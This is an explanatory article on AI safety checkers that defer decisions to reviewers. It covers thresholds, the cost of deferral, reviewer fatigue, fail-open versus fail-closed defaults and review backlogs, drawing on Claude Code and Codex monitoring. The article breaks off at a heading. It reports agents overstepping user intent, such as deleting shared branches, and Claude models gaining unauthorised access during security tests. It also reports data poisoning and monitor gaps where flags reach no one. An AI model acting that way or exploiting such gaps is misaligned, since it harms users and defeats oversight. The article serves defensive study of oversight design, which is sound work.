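# What happens when AI safety checkers defer most of their decisions

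## What does a safety checker do when it abstains?

An AI safety checker is an automated system that judges whether what another AI system reads, writes or does is safe. Some checkers are classifiers, which sort a text or an action into categories such as "harmful" and "harmless". Others are monitors, usually language models that read the record of an AI system's work and look for problems. Others are verifiers, which test an output against a rule or specification. AI companies run checkers on chatbot conversations, on the commands that AI programming tools try to execute, and on the AI systems that do the companies' own internal work.

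A checker can allow a case or block it, and many can also decline to decide and pass the case on. Researchers call this abstaining or deferring, and the person or AI system that then decides the case is the reviewer. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) recounts that C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between a classifier's error rate and its rejection rate, the share of cases it declines to decide, in papers of 1957 and 1970. Mao treats abstention as a special case of deferral, with a single expert and a fixed penalty for every case that the classifier hands over.

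### One command, three outcomes

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software on someone's computer. It edits files, fetches web pages and runs commands, some of which can't be undone. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sells a coding agent called Claude Code. In one incident from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a code base. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match them and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

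Fixed rules handle the easy commands before any model evaluates them. In Claude Code's auto mode, most actions that match one of the user's allow, ask or deny rules are resolved immediately, according to Anthropic's documentation. Most file reads and most edits to files in the project folder also go ahead. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, as the branch deletion would.

Suppose the classifier gives every command a score p between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the command is harmful. A threshold is a score at which the checker switches from one answer to another. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, set out a rule with two thresholds, a lower one (τ_l) and an upper one (τ_u). Applied to commands, it reads:

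- allow if p < τ_l
- defer if τ_l ≤ p < τ_u
- block if p ≥ τ_u

Suppose a checker allows commands that score below 0.2, blocks those that score above 0.9, and defers the rest. A command that fetches a public web page scores 0.03, so it runs. A command that would send a file of passwords to an unknown server scores 0.97, so the checker blocks it. The branch deletion scores 0.6. If the scores are well calibrated, 60 of every 100 commands with that score are harmful. Allowing all 100 would let 60 harmful commands through, and blocking them all would stop 40 harmless ones, so the checker defers. How wide to make the middle band depends on how bad mistakes are compared with the burden of reviews.

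Working systems are less tidy than the textbook version. Claude Code's classifier, for example, gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a score. A fast pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower pass reasons about whatever the fast one flagged. If the slower pass also decides to block, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. Anthropic lists the branch deletion among the actions that auto mode should block. Claude Code usually involves the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, when it goes back to asking for approval. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so this is now an ordinary way for programmers to encounter a checker.

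### Measuring a checker that can defer

Take an invented week in which an agent issues 1,000 commands, 20 of them harmful, and a cautious checker sorts them as follows.

| Checker's answer | Commands | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 195 | 1 | 194 |
| Block | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Defer | 800 | 15 | 785 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 2%. The checker defers on 800 of the 1,000 commands, so its deferral rate is 80% and its coverage, the share it decides itself, is 20%. Selective risk is the error rate on only the cases it decides. The checker got two of its 200 decisions wrong, allowing one harmful command and blocking one harmless one, so its selective risk is 1%.

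The catch rate is the share of harmful cases that a checker or reviewer stops, and the miss rate is the share they don't stop. On its own, the checker stopped 4 of the 20 harmful commands, a catch rate of 20%. Counting only the 5 harmful commands it decided would raise that to 80%, so a published catch rate means little without its denominator. The false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that a checker flags or blocks, also depends on how deferrals are counted. The checker blocked 1 of 980 harmless commands, about 0.1%, but it deferred another 785. If those deferrals count as false alarms because a programmer has to answer a question about each one, the rate is 80%.

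Anthropic reports that Claude Code's classifier had a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted, though with so few cases, a single action moves that figure by about two percentage points. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR", meaning to tidy a proposed code change, does not obviously authorise overwriting the project's history.

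The deferral rate also depends on whether it counts actions referred to another AI system or only those referred to a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI in April 2026, gives an illustrative snapshot of the company's coding agent, Codex, which works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment with limited access to files and the network. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to a second AI system for review. That system denied seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those cases, and stopped and asked the user in the other three. The deferral rate is therefore 7.2% if it counts every action sent to the second system, and 0.03% if it counts only those that reached the user.

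### Four practices that share a name

Engineers use "abstain", "defer", "escalate" and "flag" loosely, for arrangements that differ greatly in how much harm they can prevent.

The most familiar response is to ask a person before the action happens. The agent stops, and the command runs only if the user approves it. The protection depends on how carefully the user reads each prompt, and people read less carefully when they have to approve many requests that are mostly harmless. This decline in attention is called approval fatigue.

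A system can instead quarantine the case so that it cannot take effect until someone resolves it. Claude Code supports this through hooks, small programs that a user or company can attach to the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, a hook that runs before an action can return "allow", "deny", "ask" or "defer". "Ask" prompts the user, whereas "defer", which Anthropic uses in a narrower sense than researchers do, ends the agent's turn and leaves the command pending until another program supplies an answer. There is no time limit, although Claude Code deletes the stored session after 30 days by default. Deferring works only in runs without an interactive user, and only if the agent makes a single request in that turn. If the agent makes several at once, Claude Code ignores the "defer" with a warning and sends the action through its normal permission process.

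A checker can also flag an action for review after it has taken effect. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how AI companies use this practice, known as offline monitoring, on the agents that do their internal work. A monitor reads transcripts of what the agents did and flags suspicious activity, later filters may discard some of the flags, and human reviewers judge what remains and choose a response. OpenAI offers its customers a related service. Its developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that an action may already be complete when the monitor finds a concern, and that stopping the conversation does not undo it. Offline monitoring cannot prevent the action that raised the flag, but it can catch an agent before it does more damage and help the company learn about its models.

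A blocking check can stop an action because it runs first. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. OpenAI's internal arrangement falls somewhere between the two designs. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring tools should alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the activity automatically if staff cannot resolve the alert in that time. An agent could therefore do a good deal before it is paused.

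The weakest arrangement is to return "unknown" with no one assigned to act on it. Much of the theory stops there. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which deals with scientific reasoning, defines a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that produces an answer and one that determines whether the system gives it. When the system withholds the answer, it outputs the symbol ⊥, for abstention. That is enough for a question about science, because the reader just goes without an answer. A command waiting to run also needs a decision, because it will either run or not.

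In practice, some flags reach no one. For some kinds of request, OpenAI's monitoring service raises alerts without stopping anything, and customers receive them only if they have configured a web address for them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a more serious case. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging of Anthropic's bioweapon safeguards on the platforms where contractors rate its models. Flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

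### When nobody answers

Deferred cases sometimes go unreviewed because reviewers are asleep, busy or absent, or because software crashes. Every system that defers therefore has a default outcome for cases that nobody reviews in time. The case either goes ahead, which security engineers call failing open, or stays held, which they call failing closed.

When a check in Claude Code returns no verdict, the action may proceed or be blocked, depending on the check. If a hook crashes or runs out of time, the action normally continues as if the hook had given no verdict, although it may still meet another permission check. Anthropic warns that a policy hook with a mistyped file path "lets everything through", and offers a setting that makes a failed hook block the action. Auto mode has the opposite default. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code denies an action if Anthropic's server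 was supposed to review it but returns no verdict. Under manual permissions, Claude Code also denies a request when no person or program is available to approve it.

OpenAI's Codex distinguishes between refusals caused by a timeout and refusals caused by the reviewing system's objection. After a timeout, the agent is told that the timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe, according to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the feature. This is sensible, since an agent that mistook a timeout for a judgment would draw the wrong lesson about what it may do. But it also shows how easily a log can record unreviewed actions and rejected ones in the same way.

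Offline monitoring reviews actions after they have happened, so the operator can't choose whether to allow or block them when the checker abstains. If the checker runs beforehand, the operator can either let unreviewed actions proceed (failing open) or block them (failing closed). Failing open lets through any harmful actions among them, while failing closed also stops the harmless ones, which are nearly all of them when harmful actions are rare.

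### What 99% accuracy leaves out

Of the 1,000 commands, the checker decided 200 and got 198 of those right, so its maker could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy. But the checker deferred the other 800, including 15 of the 20 harmful commands, and the 99% figure doesn't cover any of them.

If the deferred commands all run without review, 16 of the 20 harmful commands take effect: the 15 that the checker deferred and the one that it wrongly allowed. If the deferred commands are all held, only the wrongly allowed one takes effect, but 785 harmless commands do not run. If a reviewer judges all 800 correctly, still only one harmful command takes effect, and the 785 harmless ones run. Muric and Minton assume such a reviewer in their model, which is reasonable for isolating the effect of the thresholds but does not describe a tired programmer well. The checker's accuracy is 99% in all three cases.

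A checker can raise its accuracy by deciding fewer cases. One that allows a few plainly harmless commands and defers everything else makes no errors, but its catch rate is zero. Researchers therefore report selective risk together with coverage, for instance as the risk at 70% coverage. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) accept that selective risk is useful for telling a patient how far to trust a diagnosis the system made. They object to using it to measure the whole classifier because it ignores the rejected cases. Their alternative, generalized risk, divides the errors on decided cases by the total number of cases. In the earlier example, with 2 errors in 1,000 cases, the generalized risk is 0.2%.

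This is a better basis for comparing classifiers, but a deferred case still doesn't count as an error, whatever happens to it afterwards. In the example, the harm ranged from one command to 16 while both measures stayed the same. Researchers need to establish how the share of cases a checker defers affects the harm that gets through the whole system, after the deferred cases have been reviewed or given the default outcome.

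## When does a checker defer most of what it sees?

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) restates C. K. Chow's 1970 rule that the best classifier abstains when the expected penalty from deciding exceeds the penalty for abstaining. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and k for abstaining. With two classes, the classifier then abstains when its estimated probability of the positive class is between k and 1 − k, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out. At k = 0.2, it decides only cases with a probability below 0.2 or above 0.8. If k exceeds 0.5, it never abstains, because choosing the likelier class has an expected penalty of at most 0.5.

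The band is symmetric because the rule weights both kinds of error equally. Deleting a company's database is much worse than making a programmer retype a harmless command, so a safety checker needs two thresholds that can be set independently. *MOBA* (2019) describes such models for problems where one kind of error is worse than the other.

### Pricing a deferral

Let p be the probability that a command is harmful, L the cost of a miss, B the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless command and R the cost of a review. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, the expected costs are:

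- allow: pL
- block: (1 − p)B
- defer: R

Deferring has a lower expected loss than allowing when p > R/L, and a lower expected loss than blocking when p < 1 − R/B, so the checker should defer when R/L < p < 1 − R/B. With L = 1,000, B = 10 and R = 1, it should defer when p is between 0.001 and 0.9.

A band that covers 90% of the scale may not contain 90% of the commands. If most commands score below 0.001, the checker allows most of them. But that limit is hard to meet, because the checker has to pick out groups of commands in which fewer than one in a thousand is harmful. The cautious checker in the invented week allowed 195 commands, one of them harmful, a rate of about 0.5%. Even those commands should have gone to a perfect reviewer, since 195 reviews count as a loss of 195 and the single miss counts as a loss of 1,000.

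Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found this effect in a guard for coding agents that could only allow an action or escalate it to a person. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, and fixed rules and a language model gave each one a risk score from 0 to 100. The penalty was 50 for allowing an action that belonged in the "blocked" category and 1 for escalating a safe one. The policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything. With a stronger scoring model, the guard could still safely allow only a small fraction of the actions.

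The test set made that outcome likely because Turan weighted it towards hard cases. By Turan's labels, 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking, whereas nearly all of a real agent's commands are harmless. Turan also notes that escalating everything would not have been the lowest-cost policy under a less extreme cost ratio. The experiment shows that steep costs and ambiguous cases can together lead a guard to defer almost everything, but it doesn't establish what deferral rate an operator should expect on ordinary traffic.

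### When the reviewer misses things

Now suppose the reviewer catches only a share c of the harmful cases and, for simplicity, never rejects a harmless one. The expected loss from deferring is now R + p(1 − c)L, because the harm that the reviewer misses still happens. Deferring is better than allowing when p > R/(cL). It is better than blocking when R + p(1 − c)L < (1 − p)B, which rearranges to p < (B − R)/(B + (1 − c)L).

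With the same prices as before, the band depends on the reviewer as follows.

| Reviewer's catch rate | Defer when p lies between |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 and 0.9 |
| 90% | 0.0011 and 0.082 |
| 50% | 0.002 and 0.018 |
| 15% | 0.0067 and 0.0105 |
| 10% | never |

If a reviewer misses just one harmful case in ten, the upper limit falls from 0.9 to about 0.08, because a tenth of a very large loss is still a large loss. If the reviewer catches less than about 10% of harmful cases, no command is worth deferring.

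For the branch deletion that scored 0.6, the expected loss is 1 if the checker defers to a perfect reviewer and 4 if it blocks the command, so it should defer. If the reviewer catches only 15% of harmful cases, the expected loss from deferring rises to 511, while blocking stays at 4, so the checker should block. A rule that assumes perfect reviewers would defer far too much, because it would still defer this command and nearly everything else that scores between 0.001 and 0.9.

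The drawback of the correction is that many of the cases that leave the band end up blocked. At a catch rate of 15%, blocking has the lowest expected loss for a command with only a 2% chance of being harmful. An operator who finds that absurd has probably set B too low. The calculation also makes deferral look better than it is. The band would narrow further if reviewers sometimes rejected harmless commands, and R won't stay at 1 once cases arrive faster than reviewers can read them.

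### Training the rule on the reviewer

There is no standard value for c, and it differs from one kind of case to another. Learning-to-defer methods train the deferral rule on which cases the reviewer gets right. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) sets out the standard version. Each training example contains the input, the correct answer and the reviewer's answer. The system incurs a loss of 1 whenever the final answer is wrong, whether the classifier or the reviewer gave it. The optimal rule is to defer when the reviewer is at least as likely as the classifier to be right on the case.

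Suppose a classifier is 70% sure of its answer and the reviewer gets only 60% of similar cases right. A rule that defers every case below 80% confidence would send this one to the reviewer and make the result worse, whereas learning to defer would leave it with the classifier. Mao recounts a related argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that abstaining on low confidence is generally suboptimal unless the underlying classifier is the best possible one.

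Mou and colleagues designed a system for reviewers whose accuracy changes during a shift. It learns how accuracy varies over time and records whether the reviewer's recent decisions were correct. In one experiment, a simulated reviewer followed the accuracy curve of a real image annotator who deteriorated sharply towards the end of a session. The classifier and reviewer together reached 90.4% accuracy with the ordinary method and 93.7% with the adaptive one, largely because the adaptive method deferred fewer images when the reviewer was doing badly. The gain was similar when they replayed the annotator's real answers, though there were only 200 of them. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead models the reviewer's accuracy as a function of workload.

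These systems learn about the reviewer only from the cases they defer. A system that has almost stopped deferring cannot detect that the reviewer has rested and recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check.

Counting all errors equally would be a serious mistake in a safety checker. If 2% of commands are harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time and would score well under the standard training objective. A safety version of the objective has to weight each missed harm by L. The broader framework that Mao describes allows this because its penalties can depend on both the case and its correct label.

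The method also requires knowing which of the reviewer's decisions were correct, and for agent actions that is often open to dispute. Turan had language models play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The three reviewers agreed only moderately on the 125 actions, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

### Scores that sort cases badly

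The number of cases that fall in the band depends on the checker's scores, as well as on the prices and reviewers that determine the band. A checker that can't tell harmful commands from harmless ones could at best give every command the base rate, which is 0.02 in the invented week, and under the perfect-reviewer rule it would defer them all.

The scoring method can greatly affect how many programming tasks a system defers. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) compared two ways of deciding when a coding model should decline a task, using the same model and the same 20% tolerance for risk on accepted tasks. With a score based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to the model, the system had to refuse over 80% of tasks. With the paper's own method, it refused 30%.

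*CorrectGuard* (2026) trains a second model to estimate whether an AI security guardrail's decision is right, so that doubtful decisions can be deferred. For one guardrail, Qwen3Guard, only about 36% of decisions could stand if the operator accepted a 10% error rate among them, and the other 64% would be deferred. The figure comes from an evaluation, not a running product.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure the shortfall against an ideal. Take a classifier that is right on 90% of all cases. If its confidence scores ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, it could decide 90% of cases without an error. At 95% coverage, its accuracy would be 90/95, or 94.7%. The selective classification gap is the difference between this ideal accuracy and the accuracy the classifier really achieves at the same coverage. They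 bound the gap by the sum of five terms:

- Bayes noise: the input doesn't settle the answer, as with an ambiguous instruction.
- Approximation error: the model is too limited to represent the best rule.
- Ranking error: some wrong answers get higher confidence than right ones.
- Statistical noise: the test set is finite, so measured accuracy and thresholds are uncertain.
- Practical slack: training stopped short of the optimum, or the data have changed since.

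The sum is an upper limit on the gap, and the terms interact. A larger model, for example, may reduce both approximation error and ranking error.

Untrustworthy scores are commonly fixed by calibration, which adjusts them to match observed frequencies. Any adjustment that preserves the order of the scores leaves the gap unchanged, because the classifier still accepts the same cases first. Rabanser and Papernot tested this on an image benchmark with three kinds of neural network. Temperature scaling, a popular adjustment that can reorder cases slightly, made the scores much better calibrated but barely changed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it can change which cases rank highest.

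Calibration still matters for a safety checker, because the limits of the deferral band are absolute probabilities. If 1% of the commands scored at 0.0005 are harmful, the checker will allow commands that it should have deferred or blocked. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Rabanser and Papernot's analysis treats all errors as equally serious and leaves weighting them differently to future work, so it can assess how well a checker ranks commands but not how serious its remaining mistakes would be.

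### Unfamiliar inputs and missing evidence

Inputs unlike the training data can raise the deferral rate by pushing scores towards the middle. The operator can see that rise, so it is less of a problem than scores that stay confident but become wrong. Rabanser and Papernot found that as they corrupted images more severely, the gap widened and abstention became worse at isolating the easy cases.

Deferring more doesn't always help in these conditions. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, distinguishes uncertainty caused by too few observations from uncertainty caused by a changed context. When observations were scarce, raising the confidence threshold improved the remaining decisions almost steadily in film recommendation, online shopping and clinical triage. Doku then split film ratings by date, so that the system had to predict later tastes from earlier ones. In this test, a confidence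 score based on the number of past observations did no better than abstaining at random, and raising the threshold made the remaining decisions worse at three points. Scores that accounted for recency or disagreement between models reduced this to one or two points.

Sometimes a checker abstains because it lacks a fact it needs. *Region-Guided Food-Package Evidence Extraction and Abstention-Aware Draft R3337 Screening* (Nagayi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear example from outside AI safety, a system that judges from photographs whether South African food products would need a health warning under draft regulations. The system abstains on most of its cases. To call for a sugar warning on a solid food, it needs evidence of added sugar and a reading above 10 grams per 100 grams. It must also establish that the product is solid, because liquids have a different limit.

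Fixed rules decided only 83 of 442 products (18.8%). They abstained on the other 359, mainly because the software could not recover the required evidence from the photographs, and a different threshold would not have supplied it. For example, the software had an accepted sugar value for only 170 products and found no ingredient list for 54.

The researchers then had a second model, which reads both images and text, re-examine the unresolved parts of the packages. It could fill in missing facts but could not decide on a product itself. Applying the same fixed rules to the fuller evidence settled 94 more products, raising the share decided to 40.0%. The system still abstained on 265.

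Accuracy is harder to judge because the researchers checked decisions on only 60 products. On those, the rules got 30 of 31 decisions right before the second model's help and 38 of 39 afterwards. The second model's evidence was less reliable, with 47 of 61 usable nutrition readings correct. For a packet of split peas, it read 0.7 grams of sugar when the label said 2.7. This didn't change the decision because both values were far below the limit, but a similar error near the limit could have reversed it.

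A coding agent's checker can lack evidence in the same way. In the branch deletion, the missing fact was which copies the user meant. If the conversation doesn't make that clear, a more precise score won't either, so it's more useful to ask the user.

### Guarantees that force abstention

An operator can also promise a low error rate and let the deferral rate rise as far as necessary to meet it. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a formula for the minimum abstention this requires. If a model errs on a share μ of all cases, and the operator wants an error rate of at most α among the cases it decides, the model would have to abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the cases, even if every abstention removed an error. On one set of factual questions, the models Kotte tested were wrong 80.4% of the time on average, so a 10% target would require abstaining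 on at least 78.2% of the questions.

The minimum deferral rate is small for an accurate checker. One that errs on 5% of cases and must guarantee an error rate of at most 1% has to defer at least about 4% of cases. If it defers 60%, the guarantee alone doesn't explain why, and poor ranking is a likely cause. Having too few labelled examples can also raise the rate, because a statistical certificate needs a margin for sampling error.

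Conformal methods are a common way to provide such guarantees without assuming that the model's probabilities are right. In the basic version, the operator sets aside labelled cases that the model did not train on and uses the model to score how poorly the correct label fits each one. The operator then chooses a cut-off that includes, say, 90% of the correct labels. For a new case, the method lists every label whose score falls within the cut-off. The checker allows the case if the list contains only "harmless", blocks it if the list contains only "harmful", and defers if the list contains both labels or neither. The list will include the correct label at least 90% of the time on average, provided that new cases resemble the ones set aside.

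When harm is rare, a method can meet a 90% average target by handling harmless cases well and missing nearly all the harmful ones. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested this on 15 datasets, including card fraud and truck failures. With a 90% target, the basic method's lists included the correct label for only 30.5% of rare-class cases, and the system abstained on 12.5% of all cases. Separate cut-offs for each class raised that share to 92.2% and abstention to 38.3%. A version that also accounted for error costs reached 97.7% but abstained on 71.9% of cases. The researchers estimated that human review saved money overall only while reviewers erred on fewer than 18% of the cases they received.

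A checker can meet a guaranteed limit on missed attacks without deferring any decisions. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a search for instructions that keep a language model's missed-attack rate below a certified limit while letting through as many harmless requests as possible. A stricter limit makes the model refuse more harmless requests.

All these certificates depend on new cases resembling the old ones. When Kotte calibrated a threshold on one dataset and applied it to another, the error rate exceeded the promised limit in 14 of 16 trials. A separate monitor that received the correct answer after every case certified none of the 16. This avoided false certificates, but an operator who required a certificate before acting would have had to defer every case.

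Formal verifiers, which try to prove that a program meets a specification, defer when they run out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample. The time needed to search for a proof can grow very quickly with the size of the program, and no algorithm can settle every question about what programs do. Longer time limits therefore reduce the number of unresolved cases but can't eliminate them. Some safe programs are hard to prove safe. If the operator allows only what the verifier has proved, the deferral rate depends heavily on the time limit and on how complicated the programs are.

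### Uncertainty as a pretext

An institution can also manufacture uncertainty. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, imagine a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Because refusing them openly might attract a regulator's attention, the lender labels them "uncertain" and sends them into a slow review with burdensome requirements. Many give up, and the records show few outright refusals.

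The researchers built a training method called Mirage to show that this is feasible. Mirage trains a model normally except on a chosen group, where it trains the model to spread its confidence almost evenly over the possible answers, with slightly more on the correct one. The model's best guess stays correct, but its confidence drops below the threshold for a decision. In a test on credit data, the target group was people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. Accuracy within that group was 93.6% before the manipulation and 93.7% after, so an audit of accuracy would not have detected it.

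A calibration audit can detect the manipulation because the manipulated model is right much more often than its confidence implies. In the researchers' remedy, an auditor supplies test cases and the institution must prove that its model's confidence matches its accuracy on them. It does so with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that establishes a claim without revealing the model. The audit will miss the manipulation if the test cases leave out the targeted group. Poor calibration can also have innocent causes, so a bad result calls for investigation but doesn't prove intent. The proof can also be slow, taking under half a second per case for the credit model but more than five minutes per image for a large vision model. The researchers demonstrated the manipulation on public datasets and did not report a lender that had used it.

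Outsiders can also create uncertainty deliberately. Rabanser and colleagues describe work by Lorenz and colleagues (2023) in which attackers poison a model's training data so that many inputs trigger the fallback procedure, which makes the service less available or gives people more work.

Deferral can also unintentionally affect some groups more than others, a risk for underrepresented groups that Jones and colleagues studied in 2021. A checker trained on few examples from a group will often be less certain about that group's requests. Suppose 90% of requests are from users whose language the checker handles well, and it defers 5% of these to a reviewer. The other 10% are from users whose language it handles badly, and it defers 40% of these. The overall deferral rate is only 8.5%, which obscures the much higher rate for the smaller group.

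## How safe is the whole system once deferred cases are counted?

A harmful action can get past a deferring checker in three ways. The checker may allow it, a reviewer may approve it after the checker defers it, or it may go ahead by default because nobody reviews it in time. Adding these together gives the miss rate of the whole system, M:

M = a + d[r(1 − c) + (1 − r)o]

Each letter stands for a share or a probability between 0 and 1:

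- a: the share of harmful cases that the checker allows
- d: the share of harmful cases that the checker defers
- r: the share of deferred cases that someone reviews
- c: the reviewer's catch rate
- o: the chance that an unreviewed case goes ahead

The share d covers only harmful cases, so it differs from the deferral rate, which also counts harmless ones. In the hypothetical week of 1,000 commands, the checker deferred 80% of all commands but 75% of the harmful ones.

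The formula assumes that blocks are final and that reviewers pick deferred cases at random, so a harmful case is as likely to be reviewed as a harmless one.

### Four ways to handle one day's actions

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, 20 of them harmful. A cautious checker defers 60,000 actions, including 18 of the harmful ones. It allows one of the other two harmful actions and blocks one, so a is 0.05 and d is 0.9. Staff can carefully review 6,000 actions a day. The table shows what gets through on an average day under three ways of handling the deferred actions, and under a more selective checker.

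| Arrangement | r | c | o | Harmful actions that get through | Actions left on hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review of a random 6,000, the rest allowed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 17.4 | 0 |
| Hurried review of all 60,000 | 1 | 0.15 | n/a | 16.3 | 0 |
| Careful review of a random 6,000, the rest held | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.2 | 54,000 |
| Selective checker defers 5,000, careful review of all | 1 | 0.8 | n/a | 7.8 | 0 |

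In the top row, the 6,000 reviewed actions are a tenth of the deferred ones, so on average they include 1.8 of the 18 harmful actions deferred. Reviewers miss a tenth of those, or 0.18. The other 16.2 go ahead without review, and the checker allowed one more, so about 17.4 harmful actions go ahead in total.

When unreviewed cases go ahead, the formula simplifies to M = a + d(1 − rc), so the protection from reviewers depends on the product rc. This is 0.09 for the careful team and 0.15 for the hurried one, a figure that allows for approval fatigue. Glancing at everything is therefore slightly better here than reading a tenth of it properly, although neither gives much protection. The careful team's rc would be 0.9 if it faced only 6,000 deferred actions, but it faces 60,000 and can read only a tenth of them.

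The selective checker defers 5,000 actions, including 14 harmful ones. It allows five other harmful actions and blocks one. Judged only on the actions it decides itself, it is worse than the cautious checker because it allows five times as many harmful ones. But staff have time to read everything it defers, so the whole system lets through less than half as much harm as the cautious checker's system does with either careful sampling or hurried review.

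That result depends on the checker ranking cases well. The 5,000 deferred actions are 5% of the total but include 70% of the harmful ones. If the checker had chosen them at random, they would have included about one harmful action, and about 18 would have got through. A weaker ranking could still beat hurried review of everything. If the checker still blocks one harmful action and defers h others, 19 − 0.8h get through, which is fewer than with hurried review once h reaches four.

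Good ranking would also make the cautious checker safer to use. Suppose staff sort its 60,000 deferred actions by score and review the top 5,000, which include the same 14 harmful actions. With a catch rate of 80%, reviewers miss 2.8 of them. Another four harmful deferred actions go ahead without review, and the checker itself allows one, so the total is again 7.8. If unreviewed actions go ahead, then, a wide deferral band does no harm in itself, provided that reviewers start with the cases most likely to be harmful and don't try to get through them all.

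Which cases should be deferred depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Muric and Minton choose thresholds that maximise the number of correct decisions within a fixed review budget. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a perfect reviewer adds the most on cases with a 50% chance of being harmful, and less the further the chance is from 50%. In safety, though, a miss can be far worse than a wrong block. If it is 100 times as bad, the most valuable case to review has about a 1% chance of being harmful, because a checker deciding alone would have almost equal reason to allow or block it.

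An operator would have to estimate all these quantities, and *a* is particularly hard to estimate because nobody normally reviews the actions a checker allows. The cautious checker allows nearly 40,000 actions, one of them harmful. If staff spent a whole day auditing a random 6,000 of these, they would have only about a 15% chance of finding the harmful one.

### What the default outcome changes

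Holding the unreviewed actions cuts the number of harmful ones that get through from 17.4 to 1.2, with the same checker and staff. No other change in the table has as large an effect. But only about 16 of the 54,000 held actions are harmful, and holding them all stops more than half of the work the company's agents do.

The next day is worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where losses are high, limits how much work reviewers receive and calculates the backlog from one period to the next as

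Q(t+1) = max(0, Q(t) + A(t) − K)

where Q is the backlog, A the new work and K the reviewers' capacity. Here the backlog grows by 54,000 actions a day and reaches 270,000 after five days. By Little's law, a standard result about queues, the average delay equals the backlog divided by the rate at which cases leave it. At 6,000 a day, an action that joins the queue then would wait 45 days. A limit on workload protects the reviewers, but it doesn't keep the backlog from growing, and holding an action for 45 days is much the same as refusing it.

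Some designs make the refusal explicit. *SARC* (2026), a framework for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run, requires every request to a human to have a deadline, defined as the time within which the action can still be undone without mounting costs. If nobody answers by then, the system denies the action. In its worked example, an agent's purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager before the system refuses it. *SARC* rejects allowing actions by default when reviewers are unavailable, because that makes escalation "a no-op under load".

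The arithmetic supports this for harmful actions, because as the load rises, r falls towards zero and M approaches a + d, as if the checker had allowed everything it deferred. But refusal can also be unsafe, since an agent's request to close a leaking valve would expire after ten minutes too. An operator can choose the default by type of action, which puts o between 0 and 1. If half of the harmful unreviewed actions went ahead and half stayed on hold, the careful team's system would miss 9.3.

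The default also determines whether more review helps. Reviewing one more deferred case changes the chance that harm gets through from o to 1 − c. If unreviewed cases go ahead, review helps as long as reviewers catch some of the harm, but if they stay on hold, each review could release something harmful by mistake. If a company held 54,000 actions and then told its staff to clear them by the evening, its misses would rise from 1.2 to 16.3.

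In some systems, the default decision on a deferred case stands only until a human reviews it. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models a social media platform where an AI system immediately keeps or removes each post and decides whether to send it to a human reviewer. A harmful post that the AI keeps does damage in every period until a reviewer removes it, and a harmless post that it removes stays hidden until a reviewer restores it. The miss rate leaves out part of the harm in such a system, because a reviewer who catches every harmful post a day late can't prevent the harm done during that day.

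### Why queues lengthen suddenly

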